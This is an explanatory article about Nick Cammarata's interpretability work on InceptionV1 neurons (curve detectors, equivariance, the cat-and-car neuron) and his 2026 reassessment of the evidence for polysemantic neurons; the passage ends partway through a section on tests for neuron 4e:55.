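# Nick Cammarata's Circuits research at OpenAI and the belief that neural networks are hard to interpret

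## Nick Cammarata, the image model he studied, and what "black box" means

Nick Cammarata is a researcher in interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks process information and why they produce their outputs. At OpenAI, between 2019 and 2023, he studied neurons, the small computing units of a network, first in an image classifier and later in larger models. With Chris Olah and others, he published examples of neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, appears in *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. Because of such cases, many researchers came to believe that networks mix concepts arbitrarily and that studying neurons one at a time would not explain much.

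On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, took this back. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he wrote that the evidence that "convinced much of the field, including me" had been "misread". He offers the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and it covers models ranging from retrained image models to language models with trillions of parameters. But the early evidence that he says was misread mostly concerns neurons in one image model and the connections between them.

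### From a photograph to a class

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the neuron's activation. The step that turns negative totals into zero is called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". A strong input excites the neuron if its weight is positive and inhibits the neuron if its weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

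A program sets the weights during training, and nobody writes them by hand. The program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error in the final answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network works, and the people who trained it have a file of millions of numbers.

Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and also called GoogLeNet. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could consider examining them all. Its training data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Roughly a hundred of those labels are kinds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs.

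Neurons in an image model have one complication. A neuron in InceptionV1 has a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, for each neuron in the layer below, and the network slides these grids across the image, applying the same weights at every position. The result is a map with one number per position:

aₖ(x, y) = max(0, bₖ + Σ Wₖ,c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

Here k is the neuron, c runs over the neurons of the layer below, and i and j run over the cells of the grid. The sliding operation is called a convolution, and the map is called a channel. The literature on InceptionV1 counts one channel as one neuron, because the same weights produce every number in it. For example, a curve detector is a single neuron that can respond to a curve anywhere in the picture.

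This also lets us view the connection between two neurons as a picture, a 5 by 5 grid that shows where the earlier neuron has to be active to excite or inhibit the later one.

A photograph enters InceptionV1 as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A few ordinary convolutions, and pooling steps that keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, reduce it to a grid of 28 by 28 positions. Nine blocks follow, with the names 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Each block sends its input down four parallel branches (a 1-by-1 convolution, a 3-by-3, a 5-by-5 and a pooling branch) and sets the results side by side as one layer. As the signal moves up, the grid gets coarser and the list of neurons longer: 480 neurons on a 28-by-28 grid in 3b, 832 on a 14-by-14 grid in 4e, 1,024 on a 7-by-7 grid in 5b. The network then averages each neuron of 5b over its 49 positions, which leaves 1,024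 numbers for the whole photograph. A last set of weights turns these into 1,000 scores z, one per label, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability. Neurons are named by layer and number, so 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, is neuron 55 in layer 4e.

The branches make the weights somewhat harder to read. The 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 branches begin with a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the layer below to fewer channels, so two sets of weights lie between one layer and the next. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two together and displayed the product. They noted that this ignores a ReLU between them, which makes their weight diagrams a close approximation.

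Early layers of InceptionV1 contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones contain detectors for wheels, floppy ears and whole dog heads. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a "direction", meaning any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another, for example). A single neuron is the simplest case. In practice the team mostly worked with single neurons, and much of the later argument is about whether they were right to do so.

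### Two ways of looking at a neuron

Anyone with the weights can compute every activation in InceptionV1 exactly. The hard part is saying what a neuron's activation means. To work that out, Cammarata and his colleagues relied mainly on two kinds of picture.

Feature visualization produces an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts with random noise, runs it through the network, and calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. The program adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, then repeats the process hundreds of times or more. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Without further constraints, the procedure tends to produce an image that activates the neuron but looks like static. Researchers therefore shift, rotate or rescale the image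 a little between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes remain.

The method is attractive because it gives causal evidence. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, as Olah and colleagues pointed out for the curve detectors. But the images are strange, and someone has to interpret them. The visualization of one dog-head neuron was informative, but it showed a head with impossible geometry. An optimized image also shows only what excites a neuron most, so if a neuron has two triggers, the image may show just one.

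The other kind of picture is an ordinary photograph. The researcher runs a large collection through the network, records the neuron's activation on each image, and looks at those with the highest values, called dataset examples. They show how the neuron behaves on real input and can reveal a second kind of trigger that the artificial image missed. But they are only evidence of correlation. Photographs of dogs also show fur, so the top twenty images can't be used to distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector. Images with moderate activations are also useful. For curve detectors, the team found that these images contained less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle, which supports the label "curve" better than the top images could alone.

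Olah and colleagues considered the two methods together "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron does. That seems fair for a neuron with one obvious trigger. But if a neuron has two triggers, neither method shows whether they are related. A person decides that by looking at the pictures, and in 2020 the team looked at 4e:55 and decided that cats and cars had nothing relevant in common.

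### What Cammarata did, and what his colleagues did

The articles' detailed contribution notes show that several people did this research, though press accounts from 2026 can leave the impression that one man is correcting his own experiment. Olah began the work in 2018, making the first attempts to explain neurons through their weights and building several of the tools. Gabriel Goh extended it and found the first recurring pattern in the connections. According to the notes in *Zoom In*, Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain from their weights, and studied curve detectors in detail. In 2019, he and Olah found the second famous example of mixing, a circuit in which a car detector seems to be spread across dog neurons.

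*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal, as the opening essay of a series called the Circuits thread. Olah wrote most of the text, and Cammarata helped to develop the framing and revise it. An overview of the early layers followed in April, and Cammarata was lead author of a first article on curve detectors in June. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published its sequel, *Curve Circuits*, on how the network builds those detectors, on 30 January 2021. Olah contributed the earliest understanding and Cammarata the details. Olah also built the first copy of the curve detectors by hand, and Cammarata expanded it for publication.

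By then the team had moved on to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with text. In March, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject in several forms, such as a photograph of a person and that person's written name. Goh led the project and discovered the neurons. Cammarata connected them with similar cells in the human brain, labelled more than 1,500 images for the measurements, and wrote the sections on emotion and identity. He also observed that a neuron's negative totals, which ReLU would discard, often have a meaning of their own, and that some neurons behave quite differently at medium and at strong activations. These observations got little attention at the time. He returned to both in his 2026 work, where he counts a neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately and worries about how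 far into the weak activations to look.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, came out on 9 May 2023 and was the last of Cammarata's OpenAI publications on neurons. The team had GPT-4 write short explanations of neurons in the older and smaller GPT-2, then scored how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. Cammarata had the initial idea and showed that a simple version worked, while William Saunders devised the scoring. Saunders gives a similar account in *William S's Shortform*, where he recalls refining "an idea from Nick Cammarata" into a method. This division of work matters a little because the low scores became evidence for the pessimists, and Cammarata did not design the scoring.

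Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in people believing that networks are readable. The sums involved are large. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* appeared in November 2026, a month after the essay. Its companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire's incentives are mixed. Its *On optimism for interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the field's current methods. These are second models that researchers train to split a network's activations into separate features, and if Cammarata is right, there is much less need for them. Still, his job at Goodfire is a good reason to look for results from people with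 no stake in the company.

### Three claims that share a name

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose workings one can't. A neural network isn't literally a black box, since one can inspect every weight. When people call a network a black box, they may mean that nobody can understand it at all, that single neurons are the wrong thing to study, or just that researchers have understood very little so far. One can hold any of these views without the others.

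The belief that neural networks are beyond understanding is years older than the Circuits thread. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, written when a European "right to explanation" was still a recent proposal, reported that people could know everything about what a network computes and still understand very little of how or why. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a more careful version in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights that hold its knowledge of the visual world. They concluded that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and conjectured that the same holds for brains. Their conclusion doesn't rule out that studying the weights would be worth the effort.

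In the Circuits thread, Olah and colleagues described their work as "in contrast to the typical picture of neural networks as a black box." After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they reported that the typical one was understandable. As a test of understanding, they proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. Many researchers already assumed that meaningful neurons existed, while others suspected that networks respond mostly to texture, or that people were misinterpreting neurons that seemed meaningful.

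The same essay, however, gave people a reason to doubt the neuron as the unit of study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so nobody can read it as a single relation. The essay suggested that this might happen because a network stores more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis it called superposition. On that view, which Cammarata helped to create and now rejects, networks can be understood, but only after someone has untangled them with a second model or trained them differently from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes the latter route and describes earlier work as having started from "dense, tangled networks".

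Hardly anyone disputes that researchers have made little progress so far in understanding neural networks. In 2020 the Circuits researchers wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying an MIT Technology Review article. Hilton meant this as a criticism of the 2026 essay. But his figure could be correct even if every neuron in those models had one clear meaning, because researchers would still have to find the meanings and work out what the neurons do together.

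Much of the coverage missed these distinctions. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, presented the essay as an argument that AI models "aren't indecipherable black boxes", which Cammarata and his co-authors had already said in 2020. He has changed his mind about a narrower question, whether one can read a network's own neurons as they are. The curve detectors provided the strongest early evidence that one can.

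## Curve detectors: testing one kind of neuron and reading its connections

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 neurons, and ten of them respond to curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these ten for *Curve Detectors* (2020). They hoped to convince skeptics that at least this kind of neuron has a clear meaning, or else to find out exactly where the two sides disagreed.

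Curves were a convenient choice. Most researchers already accept that the first layer of an image model contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complicated than an edge. A program can draw curves of any angle and radius, so the tests don't have to depend on photographs. And because 3b is only a few layers above the pixels, tracing the connections down to the image is practical. But programmers have never fully solved the problem of writing software by hand that finds curves in natural photographs. InceptionV1 learned to do it as a by-product of learning to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object.

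The statement that a neuron detects curves can mean several things, so the team split it into four claims. The first is that curves themselves, rather than something that often accompanies them, make the neuron fire. The second is that it fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no meaningful second function, and the fourth is that the ten neurons together cover every angle. The third claim matters most for the later argument about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated inputs.

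### The first five layers

In April 2020 the team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families whose members seemed to detect variations of the same thing. They judged each neuron by its feature visualization, dataset examples and strongest connections to the adjacent layers.

The first layer consists mostly of edge detectors, called Gabor filters, and neurons that respond to a contrast between two colours. The edge detectors in the second layer tolerate small shifts in position and respond whichever side of the edge is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines, and a few detect corners or tiny curves. Layer 3a adds detectors for triangles and small circles, and the first proper curve detectors. Layer 3b has detectors for spirals, object boundaries, very small heads and places where fur parts, as well as the ten curve detectors.

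In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a computer-vision conference, Olah (2020) estimated that the team had covered about 80% of early vision. If he was counting the same five layers, roughly 200 neurons still lacked a good explanation. He thought the team understood about 3,000 of the whole network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well".

It is hard to say how much understanding these figures represent. The team had studied some neurons for only a few minutes. They suspected that some of their families reflected real divisions in the network, but considered others just convenient groupings. They had the most trouble with layer 3b, because many of its neurons seem to be a step toward detecting some part of an animal but still respond to many other things. Automatic labels didn't help much. One existing method matched neuron 372 in 3b most closely with cats, but the team thought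 it looked like a detector for whiskers pointing left.

### What makes a curve detector fire

Most of the detailed measurements in *Curve Detectors* concern a single neuron, 3b:379, because some of them took a lot of manual work. The team began with feature visualization, which produced curves every time, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. This is good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond equally strongly to curves and something else, because such a neuron should have produced both kinds of image. But it doesn't rule out a weaker response to something unrelated.

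The team therefore looked at how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs. Before ReLU sets negative totals to zero, the neuron's total averages about −200, and it rises above zero in only 11% of cases. Strong activations are far rarer, since their frequency falls off exponentially. The team sampled images at every level, including the negative ones. The highest totals came from clear curves at the neuron's own angle. Weaker positive totals came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no arc. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's angle. So the response changes in an orderly way along the whole scale, with no obvious point where the neuron starts responding to a second subject.

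There was one awkward detail. Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so perhaps it was a clock detector. An activation is a single number for a whole patch of the image and doesn't reveal which part of the patch produced it. Fortunately, the total before ReLU is just a sum, which makes it possible to split it up exactly. Each term is a weight multiplied by the activation of one neuron in 3a at one position:

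contribution = W_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

Here c is the neuron in 3a, and i and j give the position in the grid of weights. The team took the absolute value of every contribution and used feature visualization to turn the results into a picture. This shows which parts of the photograph raised or lowered the neuron's activation. The pictures showed curves, which suggests that the neuron responds to clocks because they are round.

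Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. To include rare strong activations, the team had drawn the same number of images from each 100-unit band of the neuron's range. He used four labels. A "curve" ran across most of the image at an angle similar to the neuron's. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, an "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off, and everything else was "unrelated". The labels matched the activations well. When 3b:379 fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve.

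The weak activations are harder to interpret. Most of the time when the neuron fires, it fires weakly, and Cammarata had labelled many of those images as containing no suitable curve. Weak activations are also so common that most of the curves in ImageNet seem to fall among them or among the cases where the neuron doesn't fire at all, though labelling errors could account for part of this. For that reason the team didn't calculate what fraction of all curves the neuron catches. They asked instead how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output. For a label L, the share is

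share(L) = Σ a · p(a) · p(L | a) / Σ a · p(a)

where a runs over the positive activations, p(a) is how often each one occurs, and p(L | a) is the fraction of images at that level with the label L. By this measure, an activation of 1,000 counts as much as a hundred activations of 10. Curves and imperfect curves came to 55%.

The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. They had some evidence of labelling errors. After staring at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. When the team made contribution pictures for images he had labelled as having no curve, many showed subtle curves, and they concluded that in these cases the neuron was better at finding curves than he was.

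This may well be right, but the contribution pictures are weaker evidence here than they were for the clocks. They come from the neuron's curve-shaped weights and the activations of a layer full of line and curve detectors, so they might show something curved even when little in the photograph supports it. A second person labelling the same images would have been a better check. Only one person labelled images, for one neuron, and the result doesn't rule out a minor second function. Olah and colleagues had conceded in *Zoom In* that their arguments didn't fully exclude a rare secondary case.

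### Drawings, corners and rotated photographs

Artificial drawings remove much of this ambiguity. Neuroscientists often test cells in the visual system with simple drawn shapes, and the team did the same with the neurons, varying the angle and radius of a curve on a plain background. The drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. They contained no fur, clock faces or wheels, so none of those can be necessary for a strong activation. Changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

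The team also tested whether the neuron was simply detecting lines, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius and the curve detectors do respond somewhat to edges within a narrow band of angles. They drew corners, each made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either arm of the corner lined up with part of its curve, and most when both did. The team then rounded the corners step by step until they became smooth arcs, and the strongest response rose at every step, which would not be expected if the neuron simply detected lines. It seems more accurate to say that a line is a partial match for the curve, a corner is a better one and an arc is the best.

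In the same drawings, changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in second-layer edge detectors, so it isn't peculiar to curves. The label "curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's typical behaviour quite well, but predictions based on it could be far off for a particular image.

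To check that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. The neuron's activation peaked at its own angle and fell smoothly on either side, and as it fell, the next neuron's activation rose. This would be hard to explain if one neuron detected curves and the next detected something else, such as fur, that looked similar in the pictures.

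The ten curve detectors don't cover the circle of orientations evenly, leaving two large gaps on one side and some smaller ones on the other. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder to find curve detectors in several of the gaps that no single neuron fills.

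Curve detectors fire a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this "combing" and found it in curve detectors from many models, including models trained on photographs of places. It remains unexplained, but they suggested several possible reasons. Spokes and the marks around a clock face meet a curve at right angles, so the combination may be common in photographs. Combing might also help the neurons detect fur, or it might be a side effect of a shortcut in the way the network builds curve detectors. If the fur explanation were correct, the claim that curve detectors have no second function would need some qualification.

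### How the network builds a curve detector

The tests so far are much like a neuroscientist's tests on a cell: show the neuron images and record how it responds. But in a neural network, researchers can also read the weights. Here the weights show edge detectors combining into simple line detectors, which combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, which in turn combine into the curve detectors in 3b.

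When an early curve detector in 3a and a curve detector in 3b have the same angle, the positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid between them form an arc, and the weights around the arc are negative or close to zero. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a search for matching pieces, in which a small curve running in the right direction at any point along the arc adds to the 3b detector's total input. When the early detector has the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative, so a small curve there subtracts from the total. If the two angles are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the arc where the two line up better.

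Line detectors contribute in the same way, by exciting the curve detector wherever the line would be tangent to the arc. For example, if a curve detector responds to the upper part of a circle, horizontal line detectors have positive weights in the middle of the arc, where the tangent is horizontal. Detectors for lines that slope upwards to the right have positive weights at the left end, and detectors for lines that slope downwards to the right have positive weights at the right end.

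Suppose the image shows the top of a wheel. Lines and small curves run in the right direction at every point along the arc, so they all add to the total and the neuron fires strongly. A straight horizontal line matches only in the middle and gives a weaker response. The bottom of the wheel curves the other way, so it activates early detectors with negative weights and pushes the total below zero. The team had already measured these responses on drawings and photographs. The weak response to edges looks like a consequence of how the network detects curves, so there's no need to suppose that the neuron also serves as an edge detector.

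The weights probably also explain a difference between the two layers. The curve detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the team called these responses "echoes". The ones in 3b have no echoes, and inhibition from opposite curves could be what removes them.

The connections to the next layer, 4a, are also consistent with 3b:379 being a curve detector. Neurons in 4a combine curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. For example, a circle detector can be built from curve detectors at every angle, each exciting it at the position where its arc would fall on the circle. If 3b:379 were really a fur detector, it would contribute little to detecting circles.

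But this account covers only the large weights. Each curve detector also has many small connections to other neurons, and Olah and colleagues didn't know what those were for. They saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but many small weights can add up. This matters most for weak activations, where a small increase is enough to bring the total above zero. The hand-labelled photographs were also least conclusive for weak activations.

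In 4a it also becomes harder to say what counts as a curve. Neuron 4a:406 appeared to detect curves that face upwards, but it also responded at two other angles, which was confusing. Dataset examples showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the team decided that it was better described as a detector for tilted circles. This description also explained the extra responses. The team offered the neuron as an example of how subjective these labels can be.

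### One pattern at ten angles

The ten curve detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, so most of the work of explaining their weights is the same for each neuron. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found similar families throughout the early layers.

Equivariance is a mathematical term for this kind of symmetry. If x is an image, f(x) is the list of activations and g is a rotation, then f is equivariant when

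f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the left, g turns the image. On the right, it moves each activation along the list, to the neuron whose angle is correspondingly further round. So if a photograph makes the first curve detector fire, and the next detector's angle is 36 degrees further round, turning the photograph by 36 degrees should make that next detector fire by the same amount. (With ten evenly spaced detectors, 36 degrees is one step. The real ones aren't quite evenly spaced, so for them the equation holds only approximately.)

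There is a matching symmetry in the weights. Let φ be the angle of an early curve detector, θ the angle of a later one, and p a position in the grid of weights between them. If turning everything together leaves the weights unchanged, then

W(φ → θ, p) = K(φ − θ, R₋θ p)

where R₋θ turns the position back by the angle θ. The function K depends only on how the two neurons are turned relative to each other and on where the early one sits along the later one's arc. With ten detectors in each layer there would be 100 grids of weights between them, but under perfect symmetry ten grids would determine all the rest. Olah and colleagues compared this to finding the same function pasted in many places in a computer program, where a reader only has to understand it once.

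Their clearest illustration uses four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. The early detector at the same angle excites each one, the early detector at the opposite angle inhibits it, and the arc of weights rotates with the neuron's angle. They chose those four because the weights were clean and the spacing was even, so the example shows the pattern at its best. Elsewhere, copies can be missing, or one copy can have slightly different connections from the others, and someone who assumes perfect symmetry could overlook these exceptions.

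The team also found symmetries other than rotation. Some neurons detect the same shape at different sizes, usually in different layers, and others detect the same pattern in different colours. In the middle layers, mirror images become more common than rotations, as with dog snouts that point left or right.

To check that they weren't imagining these families, the team trained another model, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, and forced half of its neurons into sets of 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it, and it classified images very badly. Yet in 3b it learned counterparts of several families they had identified in the original, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and partings in fur. This match supports the team's classification of the original neurons, because the design required rotated copies but didn't specify what they should detect.

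*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) partly explains why such symmetry appears. It proves that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, some choice of weights gives the same function and makes every layer respect a symmetry too. The proof requires that the function essentially determines the weights, which mathematicians have established for many kinds of network but only conjecture for others. The result fits mirror images better than rotated curves. A classifier should treat a photograph of a dog and its mirror image alike, but photographs of upside-down dogs are rare, so InceptionV1 had less reason to become symmetric under full rotations. The rotated curve detectors probably owe more to the fact that curves occur at all angles within upright photographs.

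### Writing the weights by hand

If the team understood how the network detects curves, they should have been able to write a curve detector themselves. They tried this, and it is probably the most demanding test in the project. In his slides, Olah called it a "clean room" reimplementation, which is software engineers' term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying the code. A small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

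The program set the 50,000 numbers without any training, by applying a few rules repeatedly. It needed edge detectors at a range of angles, a rule for combining edges into lines and small curves, and a rule for combining those into larger curves. The second rule used positive weights where the pieces are tangent to the arc and negative weights where they oppose it. Rotating each pattern then produced the rest of its family.

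The team showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written neurons and the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* reports that their responses were approximately the same across a range of radii and angles. A person can look at twenty photographs and give a neuron a plausible label that is wrong, but a mistaken theory of how the layers fit together would be unlikely to produce a working detector after five layers of weights.

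However, the copy didn't cope with different colours and textures as well as the original, which suggests that the rules left out some of what the learned weights do. The two should also be easiest to match on drawings of curves, while the unresolved question about 3b:379 concerns weak activations on cluttered photographs. Agreement on clean drawings shows that the team had found a method sufficient to detect curves and that the learned neurons behave as though they use it, but it can't rule out that those neurons also do other things.

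A stricter test is to replace InceptionV1's learned neurons with the hand-written ones and measure how much accuracy the model keeps, since its later layers would then have to work with the copies. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open problems that builds on the Circuits work, still includes how well curve detectors can be hand-coded, whether the code can include colour and how much performance would result.

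In a separate test, the team removed a neuron from InceptionV1 that detects a head and neck facing right, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. Olah presented this alongside the hand-written weights to answer the worry that the researchers were fooling themselves. The neuron's label predicted which photographs the network would get wrong, although removing a neuron is a simpler test than rebuilding one from scratch.

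### Ten neurons out of ten thousand

The evidence that 3b contains curve detectors is strong, and I see little reason to doubt it.

The team found curve detectors in every serious image model they examined closely, so the ten neurons aren't a quirk of one model. But these ten make up about 1% of the neurons in the first five layers and 0.1% of the whole network, and the team didn't pick them at random.

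Curves are a favourable case because biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and it's easy to guess how a network might build them and what it would use them for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, describes a family of neurons that the researchers hadn't expected. Fifteen neurons in 3a respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues thought all of their tests for curve detectors would work for this family too, with some adjustments. This partly answers the objection that the approach is limited to features people would think of in advance.

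Both families are still simple geometric patterns near the input, and a program can draw them at any angle. Dog heads are harder to draw. The team suggested rendering them from three-dimensional models but acknowledged that such tests take much more effort for abstract features. They expected the weights to remain easy to study in later layers. But that depends on knowing what the neurons at both ends of a connection detect, and a mistake about one neuron would carry over into the explanation of the next.

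The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, and by the end they thought a complete investigation would fill a book. If every group of ten neurons took one researcher just a month, the whole network, which is tiny by current standards, would take more than 80 years.

In *Curve Detectors*, the team replied that this much depth is usually unnecessary. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and the months of work mostly added detail. That is encouraging, but one correct first impression doesn't show how often a quick look at a neuron gives the right answer, and a quick look was all that anyone had time for in most of InceptionV1. Cammarata later recalled that a quick look at the last layer turned up almost no neurons the team could interpret.

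## The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit: the 2020 evidence that neurons mix unrelated things

Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors wrote *Zoom In* to argue that people can understand neural networks. They compared the moment to the arrival of the microscope, which let biologists study cells, and proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, deserve serious investigation. People mostly remember the essay, though, for a neuron that mixes cats with cars and for a car detector that feeds into dog neurons.

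They made three claims:

- Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The authors called this universality.

They described all three as speculative but deliberately stated them strongly. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

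The curve detectors were strong evidence for the claims about features and circuits. Cammarata and his colleagues had only anecdotes about a few simple features to support universality, and they didn't know whether more complex features would recur in the same way. They thought that if universality was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

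The essay was well received. On a discussion forum, one early reader recommended Olah and colleagues' work for making claims concrete enough to test and perhaps to build a field on.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The essay also explains how InceptionV1 detects dog heads, a success that matters for judging its bad news. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. The network then merges the two into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

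Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases" and were surprised that training had produced it. The network separates the two cases first and then combines them, although it could have just detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

The merged neurons respond to two quite different pixel patterns, but nobody calls them polysemantic, because both patterns are dog heads. In the essay's glossary, a "multifaceted" feature is any feature that responds to several different cases, and it is polysemantic if those cases are unrelated. So to call a neuron polysemantic, a researcher has to show that its triggers have nothing relevant in common, which is much harder than showing that it has two triggers.

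### The evidence about neuron 4e:55

The cat-and-car neuron first appeared in print more than two years before *Zoom In*. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. They took such mixtures as a sign that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding networks. In 2020, *Zoom In* described the neuron slightly differently, as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

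They showed an ordinary feature visualization, a set of visualizations designed to differ from one another, and dataset examples. The varied set needs some explanation. Optimization usually produces only one kind of image, so the authors optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image they calculated a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for neurons i and j in a layer is

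Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all positions in the image. The entry is large when both neurons are active in the same places. They then wrote out each image's table as one long list, vec(G), and added this term to the quantity they were maximizing:

C = − Σ (vec(Gₚ) · vec(G_q)) / (|vec(Gₚ)| |vec(G_q)|)

Here p and q run over all pairs of different images. The fraction measures how similar the two lists are, so the term rises as the images become less alike. For 4e:55, the procedure produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

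The Gram matrix sums over all positions in an image, so it records which features occur together but not where they are. It comes from work on transferring artistic style between pictures. Using it to measure diversity should mostly reward differences in texture and material, and much less differences in layout. If a neuron responded to a particular outline, the procedure could easily fill that outline with fur in one image and polished metal in another. This is close to what the team described in 2020, when they listed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The varied images therefore can't show whether a neuron has several triggers or one trigger that comes in several materials.

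"Feature Visualization" (2017) also warned that pushing generated images to differ from one another can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. Cat eyes are among the things 4e:55 supposedly responds to. Real photographs of cats and cars from the dataset also activated the neuron, so the cats can't simply be an artifact of the method. But the photographs don't show why the neuron responds to both.

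Olah and colleagues were unusually firm in rejecting the possibility that cats and cars share something. They wrote that the neuron responded to cat parts and car parts, "not some subtle shared feature", and cited feature visualization as the proof. Feature visualization is good evidence that fur and shiny metal each raise the neuron's activation, but much weaker evidence that they do so for different reasons.

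The team's own earlier work also gave reason to ask for more evidence before accepting that a neuron responds to things with no shared appearance. In *Feature Visualization*, neuron 143 in layer 4a at first seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Varied images, some without eyes, suggested that it mostly detected fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The *Feature Visualization* appendix describes layer 4e, which contains the cat-and-car neuron. Many neurons there react to several concepts, but the appendix notes that these are "usually still visually similar". One neuron, for example, responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. By this account, a mixture with no shared appearance would have been unusual for the layer.

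### Tests that could have found a shared property

*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors and recommends them as a general toolkit. The published case for 4e:55 used two of them, feature visualization and dataset examples.

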